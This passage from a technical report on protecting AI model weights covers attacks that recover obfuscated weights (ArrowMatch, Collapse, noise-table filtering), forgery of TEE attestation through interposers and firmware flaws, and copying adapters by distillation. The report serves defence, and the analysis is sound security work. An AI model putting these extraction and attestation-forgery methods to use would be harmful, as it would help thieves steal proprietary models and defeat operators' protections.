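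The conversion has to take much less work than the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why this is hard. The TEE could hide W very well by adding a completely random matrix R. To correct the card's answer, it would then have to subtract XR, and computing XR takes as much work as computing XW in the first place. Designers therefore use transforms that are simpler to undo. Zhou and colleagues find four of them in earlier designs:

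| Transform | What it does to the weights | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | Every column, in a different place |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | The proportions between the numbers in each column |
| Sparse mask | Changes a few scattered numbers | Nearly all the other numbers |
| Low-rank mask | Adds secret amounts of the same few patterns to the columns | Everything outside those patterns |

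These remnants are useful mainly when the attacker has something to compare them with. Often that is a public model, because many companies start from one and fine-tuning usually changes its weights only slightly. For example, if fine-tuning turns a public model's column (3.1, 3.9) into (3, 4), scaling by 2 makes it (6, 8), which still points in almost the same direction as the public column. With hundreds or thousands of numbers per column, two unrelated columns rarely point the same way by chance, so the right match stands out even after shuffling.

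*Game of Arrows* (2025), as described by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that this weakness affected five widely used lightweight designs. Its attack, ArrowMatch, used the columns' directions to undo the shuffling and estimated the scaling from a small amount of data obtained by querying the protected model. *Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column before shuffling. This changes the columns' directions, and ArrowMatch then did little better than an attacker who ignored the disguised weights.

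### Why ArrowCloak failed

ArrowCloak's designers also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that this argument fails. A valid proof would show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. The designers did the reverse by rewriting their scheme in the notation of Learning with Errors, but an easy problem can also be written that way. Liu and colleagues also found that the conversion to whole numbers introduces a scaling error, and that the weights lack the random distribution that Learning with Errors requires.

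The scheme's proof is faulty, and Liu and colleagues also broke the scheme itself. The secret vector is the same for every column of a matrix, so the columns share a pattern that an attacker can find by analysing them together. After removing this pattern, the attacker can again match the rest of each column with the public model. The attack needs no queries to the protected model.

Across six combinations of model and task, the attack correctly matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. The attack on BERT took under 12 seconds. The two rebuilt image generators drew the same main subject as the originals, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

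The obvious repair is to use more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a task whose only answers are positive and negative. They also calculated how much arithmetic the TEE would do, as a share of what it would do if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

| Secret vectors per matrix | Answers that match the original model | Arithmetic left to the TEE |
|---|---|---|
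| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the rebuilt model agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without a graphics card, so the design no longer has a purpose. The figures for the TEE's workload count operations, not time, but the trade-off is so steep that faster code is unlikely to make the design worthwhile.

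### Collapse, and a stronger scheme

One could hope that a mixture of all four transforms would succeed where each one fails. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that stacking them in any order gives the same result as using each kind once:

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

Here S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D the scaling and Π the permutation. A scheme with a second shuffle or a third mask still has this form, and Zhou and colleagues developed an attack, Collapse, on the general form.

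The tests of Collapse covered five published designs and the full combination, using BERT, an image classifier and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. In each test, the attacker had the public base model and at most 1% of the task's training data. With the disguised weights, the attacker's copy averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 62.5% without them and 91.1% for a copy made from the unprotected weights. The disguise therefore gave almost no protection. Designs that changed their transforms regularly were also vulnerable, because the attacker could compare several disguised versions of the same weights.

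The disguise did stop attackers who trained directly on the disguised weights without analysing them first. They averaged about 40%, much worse than attackers get by starting from the public model.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger scheme that blends the rows and columns instead of moving and stretching whole columns. Each column the attacker sees mixes at least two real ones. Against this scheme, the attacker's copies averaged 62.2%, about the same as copies made without the disguised weights. For one block of BERT, the protected computation took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak.

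Results varied around the average. On one sentiment test with the smaller Qwen model, the attacker reached 66.9% with the disguised weights and 51.2% without them, so some information may still leak. Each figure for Collapse's accuracy comes from a single run. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues tested the scheme only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to it, and they say they do not claim universal security. ArrowCloak had equally good results against ArrowMatch when it was new, but was broken about a year later. An operator should treat the stronger scheme as unbroken but barely tested.

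### Noise that repeats

ArrowMatch, Collapse and the attack on ArrowCloak all need a public model that resembles the private one. A study from February 2026 found a weakness that does not depend on a public model, so a company that trained its model from scratch may also be vulnerable.

Some designs hide the data that passes through the model as well as the weights. The TEE adds random noise to the data before sending it to the graphics card, then subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Calculating that effect for fresh noise requires a large multiplication inside the TEE. Saini and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh noise, compared with 3.6 seconds when the TEE prepared a small table of noise in advance and mixed its entries for each request. Across their tests, fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower.

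The mixtures look random, but with a table of ten entries, they all lie in the same ten-dimensional space, however the TEE chooses the proportions. After enough observations, an attacker can work out that space and filter out the noise. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the attack worked whenever they had at least as many samples as the table had entries, and never with fewer. Larger tables only made the attack take longer.

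The attack recovered one layer's secrets in about 6 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on the GSM8K math problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers would use.

Saini and colleagues ran these attacks on simulations of the published designs. They recovered TransLinkGuard's weights, and they argue that any practical version of that design would need such a table. An implementation that used fresh noise would not have this flaw. Soter does use a table, but there they defeated a different safeguard, the hidden test questions the TEE uses to check that nobody has tampered with the card's calculations.

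### Running the whole model in protected hardware

Huang and colleagues see a general limit behind these failures. A disguised model has to give authorised users the same answers as the original, so the device must at some point combine the disguised weights and the secrets to compute the original function. An attacker who observes this step gets information that could help undo the disguise. This is an observation about existing designs, not a proof that every disguise must fail.

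A TEE that is large and fast enough for the entire model avoids the problem, because the graphics card or phone processor never exposes readable or disguised weights to the owner. The file can have ordinary encryption on disk, and the hardware decrypts it inside the protected area. Huang and colleagues report that one phone system of this kind, TZ-LLM, delays the first token by 5% to 28% and slows the rest of the answer by 1% to 5%. Liu and colleagues note that on servers, mature support for protected graphics processing is largely limited to recent NVIDIA cards.

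An operator with such hardware has little reason to use weight obfuscation. One who ships a model to older devices has fewer options and should assume that a determined device owner can eventually rebuild the model. It is safer for that operator to keep the valuable part of the model on a server.

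## What must a key service guarantee?

Every design that encrypts, damages or withholds weights depends on a key, and its designers assume that something keeps the key safe. Wang and colleagues assume this for AdaLoc, as do Ahn and colleagues for LoREnc. What a key service must guarantee depends on the kind of secret it keeps.

### Three kinds of secret

A role key in K-OTG or a key token in key-token routing authorises a request. Someone who steals one gets useful answers from the operator's server until the operator stops accepting it.

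K-OTG's server secret seeds the random transforms, so it helps only a thief who can also see the scrambled hidden states. Anyone with that access can probably read the hidden states before the hook scrambles them, so the secret is much less useful to a thief than a role key.

A decryption key makes the weights readable, and AdaLoc's record of missing weights and LoREnc's withheld matrices serve the same purpose. A thief needs the locked file as well, but can steal it long before the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes thieves who take encrypted weights and keep them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

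| Secret | What a thief gains | What replacing it repairs | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role key (K-OTG) | Useful answers for one role | Later requests | Retraining the adapter, or an exchange of keys in the service |
| Key token (key-token routing) | Answers from the revealing adapter | Later requests | A new token and a refitted router |
| Server secret (K-OTG) | The transforms, which make scrambled states readable | Later requests | Changing one value |
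| Decryption key or withheld weights | The whole model, if the thief has the locked file | Copies that the owner encrypts afterwards | Encrypting every stored copy again |

Replacing a key has no effect on a copy of an adapter or model that a thief already has in readable form.

### Replacing a role key or a key token

Khan tells operators to rotate "keys/seeds" after a leak, but replacing a role key probably takes much more work than replacing the server secret. A new server secret takes effect at the next request, and authorised users notice nothing because the transforms cancel. A role key begins every authorised training example for its role, so the adapter has learned to answer after that particular string and might print the blocking marker after an unfamiliar one. This is an inference, since Khan does not test it, but an operator should expect to retrain the adapter after changing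 a role key.

Alternatively, the service can check the user's new key and replace it with the old string before the model runs. Khan's serving algorithm would make this easy, because it already receives the key separately and adds it to the front of the prompt. The old string then becomes an internal secret, and the service has to reject it when a user types it. Otherwise the thief can keep using it, since K-OTG's hook accepts a key anywhere in the prompt.

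Key-token routing is easier to repair because neither adapter ever receives the key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy replace the token and refit the router, which they originally trained on 24,030 synthetic examples. But if an operator has several keys, replacing a stolen one also changes the embeddings of the others, because in their formula the seed for each key is its own hash plus the average hash of all the keys. If three keys have hashes of 12, 20 and 40, the average is 24 and the seeds are 36, 44 and 64. Replacing the third key with one whose hash is 70 raises the average to 34, and the seeds become 46, 54 and 104. An operator should therefore store the embeddings of the other keys, or refit the router for all of them, and then repeat the test of every possible first token.

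Restoring a backup of the router and the key data from before the theft would also undo a replacement, making the stolen key valid again.

### Keys in prompts and authorisation by the service

A key typed into a prompt can end up in screenshots and bug reports as well as logs and caches. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's paper prints in full the working key to the chatbot they built to demonstrate their design. That is harmless in a demonstration, but a company's support staff could easily expose a real key the same way. Protected hardware does not prevent this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers a reference design for running encrypted models, lists an application that logs its users' inputs among the problems the design does not solve.

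People can also share such a key without leaving a trace. An operator of key-token routing can give one token to a whole access group, but then the server cannot tell which member sent a request, and the operator has to replace everyone's token when one member leaves. With service authorisation, each person has an account that the operator can close without affecting the others. The service should check accounts at each request or issue approvals that expire within minutes, because otherwise a closed account may keep working.

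How hard a key is to guess depends on how the operator chose it. A key of n symbols, each drawn at random from s possibilities, has n × log₂ s bits of randomness, so a key token has 119 bits (20 × 5.95). Khan sets no minimum for role keys, and an operator may well pick something memorable. If the key is one of 100,000 common words followed by two digits, there are 10 million possibilities, or about 23 bits. At 100 guesses per second, an attacker could try them all in 28 hours.

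K-OTG's hook searches the whole prompt, so one long prompt could contain thousands of guesses, and a limit on requests per minute gives little protection. Key-token routing reads only the first position, so each prompt contains one guess. A login service can give better protection than either by locking an account after a few failures.

Service authorisation is therefore the better choice, but it moves the whole burden of the lock to the code around the model.

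### A service that only answers yes or no

Under service gating, the engine accepts whatever role it receives, and nothing in the weights depends on the service's reply. If someone changes the engine to treat every reply as an approval, all requests get useful answers, even if the service is perfectly secure and refuses every one.

Signatures help against a different attacker, an outsider on the network. If the service signs each approval together with the request's identifier, the role and an expiry time, the outsider cannot forge an approval or reuse an old one. But the engine checks the signature, so a changed engine can skip that step too.

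A service that holds a decryption key has more control than one that only approves or refuses requests, because an engine that ignores a refusal is left with an encrypted file. But a server normally needs the key only once, when it loads the model. After that, the service can again only approve or refuse each request, and the engine could ignore a refusal. The service therefore has to know what the server's code will do with the weights before it releases the key. Attestation is meant to provide evidence of this.

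### Attested key release, step by step

Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic set out a design for this in June 2025. It was a plan for technology that Anthropic said it was researching and building. Anthropic gave the security of model weights as one of two main reasons. The process has five steps.

1. Engineers build an image, a package that contains the serving code and everything it needs. They compute its measurement, a short code derived from its contents. Changing one byte of the image gives a completely different measurement. The model owner encrypts the weights and enters the approved measurement in the key service's release policy.

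2. When the server starts, the hardware measures the image it is loading and isolates the program's memory in a TEE.

3. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it. The hardware then signs a document that contains the measurement and the public key.

4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurement matches the approved one. If either check fails, it refuses.

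5. The service encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the document and sends it back. The program opens it with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The public key has to be inside the signed document. If the program sent it separately, someone in control of the network could replace it with their own and read the reply.

Large files usually have two layers of keys. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the service, encrypts the first. The server stores the encrypted first key beside the weights and sends it to the service for decryption. The operator can replace the second key without encrypting gigabytes of weights again, but this does not protect the weights if the first key has leaked.

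The weights also have to reach the graphics card safely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer cards with their own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100, which receive encrypted data. An operator can instead attach an ordinary card to the main processor's TEE, but the weights then travel to the card unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not airtight.

### What happens when the hook is missing

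Suppose an operator of K-OTG builds the scrambling hook into the image, and an engineer later builds a new image without it. The new image has a different measurement, so the key service does not release the key, the weights stay encrypted, and the server cannot answer anyone. K-OTG fails open on its own, but attested key release makes it fail closed in this case.

This works only if the gate is part of the image. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the image is a general loader that can run many models, so its measurement does not show which adapter or gate the server will use. An operator who wants to protect a gate has to build it into the loader, which then suits fewer models.

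The role keys and the server secret must stay out of the image, because the image is not encrypted and anyone who has it can search it. The key service should release them after attestation, together with the decryption key.

Many changes leave the measurement as it was:

| Change | What the evidence shows | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removes the hook from the image | A new measurement, so the service refuses | Nothing more is needed |
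| A setting outside the image turns the gate off | The approved measurement | Build the setting into the image, or measure it too |
| The server loads a plugin or a saved compiled model while running | The approved measurement | Allow only files that the image can verify |
| The approved code calls a layer in a way that skips the hook | The approved measurement | Test unauthorised requests before approving an image |
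| Someone starts an old image with a known flaw | A measurement that the policy may still accept | Remove old measurements from the policy |
| Someone starts the server in debug mode | Evidence of debug mode, if the policy checks for it | Refuse keys to servers in debug mode |

The vLLM setting that selects plugins is an example of the second row, because an operator normally sets it when starting the server. In NVIDIA's reference design, the evidence covers the hardware, the software inside the TEE, the state of the graphics card and a runtime policy. The runtime policy is a natural place for such settings.

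The fourth row is the hardest to fix, because measurement does not assess the code's quality. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, states that attestation proves "what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If the approved program contains a compiler that drops the hook, every server will drop it and still produce valid evidence.

The fifth row is easy to forget. After an operator fixes a flaw in the gate, the old image still exists and its measurement is still on the approved list. An attacker who controls the computer can start the old image, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Each security fix therefore also needs a policy change so that the key service stops releasing the key to the old image.

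An attacker could also break into the computers that build the image and tamper with it before anyone approves it. The approved measurement would then include the attacker's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that several parties build the image from the same source code and compare the results. This requires source code that all of them can read and a build process that always produces identical output.

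### Who controls the release policy?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account. But anyone with permission to edit its policy can in effect decrypt the model. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, change the policy to admit themselves and decrypt the model. Attestation does not protect against this, because the attacker has changed what counts as acceptable evidence.

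The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, out of reach of the cloud account. The evidence and keys must then cross an outside network, and the owner's engineers must write the checks themselves. An error in checking the signature could let an attacker's malicious image pass.

The third option puts the key service inside a TEE, where it creates the encryption key, and the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations as requiring this for the two highest of its five security levels. This option is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a service inside one would have to run without interruption to keep its keys.

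Wherever the service runs, it should log every key release. Since servers need the key only when they load the model, an owner can keep the service offline the rest of the time. A request outside a planned start then fails, and the attempt is a warning.

### Two key services in use

Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running programs in TEEs on ordinary server clusters, has a key service called Trustee. According to the project's *Attestation with Trustee*, one component checks the hardware's evidence, another supplies the approved reference values, and a third, the Key Broker Service, releases secrets. NVIDIA explains that Trustee by default refuses clients that have not presented valid evidence from a TEE.

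That default is a minimum, since valid evidence can come from a genuine TEE that runs the wrong program. To protect a gate, an operator still has to add a rule that requires the right measurement. The project also says that Trustee itself should run in a trusted environment, so using it shifts the need for trust to another machine, though one that should be smaller and easier to guard.

Microsoft's cloud offers a similar service. *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* describes how the service compares claims about a server, such as the type of TEE, the software's publisher and its version, with the conditions attached to a key. The service encrypts the key it releases with a public key that the TEE supplies. A policy that requires only a certain publisher and a recent version would probably accept a new image from the same company even if someone had forgotten to include the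 hook. A policy that requires one exact measurement would reject that image, but the operator has to update the policy with every release.

NVIDIA's reference design uses the Confidential Containers approach to deliver encrypted models to a customer's own data centre. A separate key-release authority controls the release policy. The people who run the cluster can schedule, delete or block the program but cannot read the weights or the keys through normal administration. NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against flawed serving code, physical attacks, or a corrupt or compromised administrator at the key-release authority.

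### Attacks that forge or redirect the evidence

Attestation also depends on the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to produce misleading evidence with software alone.

The host company is supposed to be unable to read a protected virtual machine, but in 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors that gave a malicious host full access to the machine's memory and let it forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the attack worked every time and needed no physical access.

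A second problem is old firmware, the software built into the processor's security components. Key services often require up-to-date firmware, and the hardware's evidence includes the version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, an attacker who runs code on outdated firmware can extract the secret behind the chip's signing keys, so the reported version no longer proves that the firmware is up to date. A key service can refuse this generation of processors.

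The evidence can also be genuine but come from the wrong computer. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied connections in which a client checks a server's attestation before sending data, and found that an attacker could divert the connection to another machine without the client noticing. None of the seven methods the team tested for tying the evidence to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

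A key service that follows step 5 should be less exposed, because it encrypts its reply so that only the private key inside the genuine TEE can decrypt it. An attacker who merely passes the evidence along cannot read the reply. Users' prompts need to be encrypted the same way, or they may reach the attacker's machine.

### Physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have also shown several attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, if only for a few minutes.

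Intel and AMD both encrypt the protected memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. The server versions don't, which allows them to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

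Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date status, which let them sign false evidence for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected graphics cards while running programs with no protection.

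In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another attack, which needs $159 worth of parts. The processor cannot detect when encrypted memory is out of date, so a device that drops some writes can make it go on using old data. On Intel's TDX, a technology for protected virtual machines, the researchers could start a machine with a backdoor and have the hardware report the measurement of a legitimate one. The effect on AMD's processors was more limited.

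For a locked model, forged evidence undoes the protection described above. A server without the hook could present the measurement of the image that includes the hook and receive the decryption key. If the key service accepts any genuine processor of that type, an attacker with a stolen copy of the encrypted weights could do this on their own server.

The manufacturers consider such attacks out of scope. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. AMD has made an exception for a firmware flaw that also required physical access, and its *SEV Firmware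 Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. Software cannot fix the interposer attacks in the same way. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines there resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device. But the position leaves a gap in the protection TEEs seem to offer. The primer on SEV-SNP explains that a cloud customer who does not trust the provider to run the software still has to trust it to guard the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as possible ways to gain access.

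The gap is widest when a model owner delivers an encrypted model to a customer's data centre, as in NVIDIA's reference design. The owner wants to hide the weights from the customer, but the customer has physical access to the servers. The owner should therefore assume that a determined customer could extract the model, and should use contracts and its choice of customers to control who gets it.

Operators can reduce the risk by limiting which machines may receive keys. Chuang and colleagues describe two approaches that some services are already introducing. One checks that a server is in a secure cloud data centre. The other accepts only listed processors that someone has confirmed to be in a safe place. With such a list, an attacker can't use an attestation key from their own server and has to get access to one of the listed machines.

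Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's advice that, for models that need protection from state-sponsored thieves, the TEE should include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their TEEs do not cover interposer attacks, so the hardware falls short of that advice and the operator has to supply the missing protection with locks, guards and checks on the hardware it receives.

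## What can someone with a valid key still take?

Even if the hook runs on every request, nobody copies the files and the key service is sound, the model still gives authorised people useful answers, as intended. They can lend their access to others, misuse what they learn, or train their own model on the answers (distillation), which produces a copy that has no hook and needs no key.

### Sharing a key

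A secret string is easy to pass on, which is one reason He and colleagues tie their feature-locking adapters to the client's login instead. But people also share logins, and by 2026 there was a large trade in them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on abuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and then resell the access. One account relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. In another case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The credentials were valid, so a login check alone could not reveal who was using them.

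Proxy services can also leak the model's answers. Anthropic says that their operators often save customers' exchanges without telling them, and that AI labs buy these records as training data. A key holder who uses such a service may unknowingly help someone copy the model.

### Misuse by insiders

Key-token routing does not address authorised insiders, whom Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave out of scope. A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour's illness gets the same adapter as a colleague who is treating that neighbour.

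A limit on requests would slow bulk collection. At 200 requests a day, the 15,000 samples that Shaaban and Elmahallawy drew in their extraction test would take 75 days. It would do little against the employee, who wants to know about one person and may need only one question. Separate adapters for separate sets of records limit what each insider can reach, and a log of named users can help an investigator afterwards.

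### Why distillation gets past the lock

To distil a model, a key holder sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Khan does not claim that K-OTG resists this and leaves the defence to rate limits, watermarks or fingerprints, and usage policies. The scrambling cannot prevent distillation, because it leaves authorised users' answers unchanged. The key holder can also leave the role key out of the training examples, so the copy answers everyone.

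The gate limits what each client can copy. A client who has paid only for coding cannot easily collect good answers in mathematics, though two clients with different permissions could pool the answers they collect.

An adapter may be easier to copy than a whole model. If the base model is public, the copier already has more than 99% of the model's weights and only has to imitate the effect of the rest.

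### StolenLoRA: copying an adapter through queries

*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025; not the AdaLoc team) tested this idea on image classifiers. The researchers trained rank-4 LoRA adapters for ViT-Base, a public vision model, one for each of five tasks, such as recognising bird species or types of room. The attacker knew the category names but had none of the training images. A language model wrote descriptions of each category, an image generator drew pictures from them, and the attacker trained a new adapter partly on the victim's answers to up to 10,000 of these pictures.

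The table compares StolenLoRA's more selective version, which queries the victim only about pictures that are difficult for the copy, with KnockoffNets, an older method that uses existing photographs. The success rate is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. For rooms, the copy's accuracy was 82.61% and the victim's was 85.52%, a success rate of 96.60%.

| Task | StolenLoRA, same base model | KnockoffNets, same base model | StolenLoRA, different base model | KnockoffNets, different base model |
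|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 83.1% | 80.5% | 56.9% | 7.7% |
| Objects | 94.5% | 90.7% | 68.8% | 43.8% |
| Rooms | 96.6% | 92.6% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| Food | 88.5% | 90.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% |
| Flowers | 88.7% | 77.3% | 62.0% | 14.4% |

The paper's abstract links the 96.60% figure to attacks that use a different base model, but the figure comes from the tests with the same base model. The best result with a different base model was 76.09%.

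Knowing the base model mattered more than the copying method. Even KnockoffNets did well with the right base model, and it beat StolenLoRA on food. An operator can therefore make copying somewhat harder by not disclosing which base model an adapter uses, although a customer may be able to guess.

The success rate does not subtract the accuracy an attacker could have reached without the victim. A good public vision model can learn to recognise many kinds of flower from generated pictures alone, so some of the copy's accuracy may not come from the stolen answers. These models also choose only from a fixed list of categories, while a language model's answers are open-ended, so the 10,000-query figure does not show how many queries someone would need to copy a legal or medical adapter.

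### VeilTune: what a training partner can learn

Sometimes a provider trains its adapter on a customer's private examples. Cryptographic protocols can hide the examples from the provider, but some protocols show the customer intermediate results from each training step. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *VeilTune* that these results can be enough to copy the adapter.

They attacked three protocols, using the language model RoBERTa-large to classify text. SAP reveals hidden states, while PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only logits, the model's scores for the possible answers. From the hidden states for one batch of 32 examples, the customer could build a copy of the provider's adapter that chose the same label as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. With logits, agreement was about 94%. Using the last 100 training steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points.

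A model that a customer trains alone on the same examples will also often agree with the provider's adapter, because both have learned the same task. Xie and colleagues found that the customer's own model reached up to 92.2% agreement on the three easier tasks, so the copies' 94% was a small gain. The evidence is stronger on RTE, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another. The customer's own model agreed with the adapter at most 72.4% of the time on that test, while the copies agreed 82.9% to 93.0% of the time.

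With logits alone, customers gained little or nothing if they used only their own training examples. The attack worked when they added public sentences to the batches as extra queries, which the protocols allow.

Hidden states leak more than logits because they contain far more numbers. For a choice between two labels, 32 examples yield 64 logits. RoBERTa-large's hidden states are each 1,024 numbers long, so a single hidden state per example yields 32,768 numbers.

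Xie and colleagues propose VeilTune, a protocol that performs the whole training step on encrypted shares that neither side can read alone. Only the provider receives the finished adapter. Its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 points of ordinary training. VeilTune protects the adapter during training, but once the provider serves it, customers can again learn from its answers.

These percentages do not apply to ordinary API customers, who normally see only text, but they do give operators a reason not to return hidden states or scores to key holders. StolenLoRA's results support the same advice, though less strongly. When the victim model returned only its chosen category instead of a probability for each one, the simpler version's accuracy on birds fell from 75.35% to 67.00%. With a different base model, hiding the probabilities sometimes helped the copier.

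### Distillation at scale in 2026

The best-documented accusations concern public chatbots and APIs, where an account serves as the key. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that it had detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

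In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

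On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against the four companies above and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the targets included GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The accused companies have said little. On February 24, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported no official statement from the first three companies accused. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* there in June. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation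 a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September claims unfounded and threatened countermeasures, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026). In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Elon Musk gave the second point some support when he admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

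Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The agencies' advisory adds official support, but it wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The detail in Anthropic's reports makes it likely that large campaigns took place, but the number of exchanges does not show how much those campaigns improved the resulting models.

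### Would rate limits help?

The figures in these accusations allow a rough test:

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |

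A limit of 100 requests a day would have affected Alibaba's busiest day, but not the average account in the other two rows. Nine accounts sending 26 requests a day each could make StolenLoRA's 10,000 queries in 45 days.

Rate limits therefore make copying harder without preventing it. They work best where extra accounts are hard to get. A company that gives keys only to its own 50 employees can limit the total number of queries. A public service first has to verify who its customers are, a step the agencies recommend, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Neither Khan nor Wang, Teng and colleagues tested a rate limit as a defence.

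### Changing the adapter or the answers

Wang, Teng and colleagues tested a defence that uses two adapters. They trained both to be accurate but to give probabilities that differed as much as possible, and the server picked one at random for each query. On the bird task with the same base model, the defence cut the accuracy of copies made with KnockoffNets, a simple method, from 70.90% to 20.78%. Copies made with the selective version of StolenLoRA, a more careful method, lost only 9.63%, apparently meaning percentage points. The team tested the defence on only one dataset.

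Giving each client its own adapter would give each client consistent answers, so it would not have the confusing effect of random switching. It would prevent one client from copying what another client's adapter had learned, and small differences between adapters might show which client a copy came from. Tracing a copy this way would work only if the differences survived distillation, which the two-adapter test did not examine.

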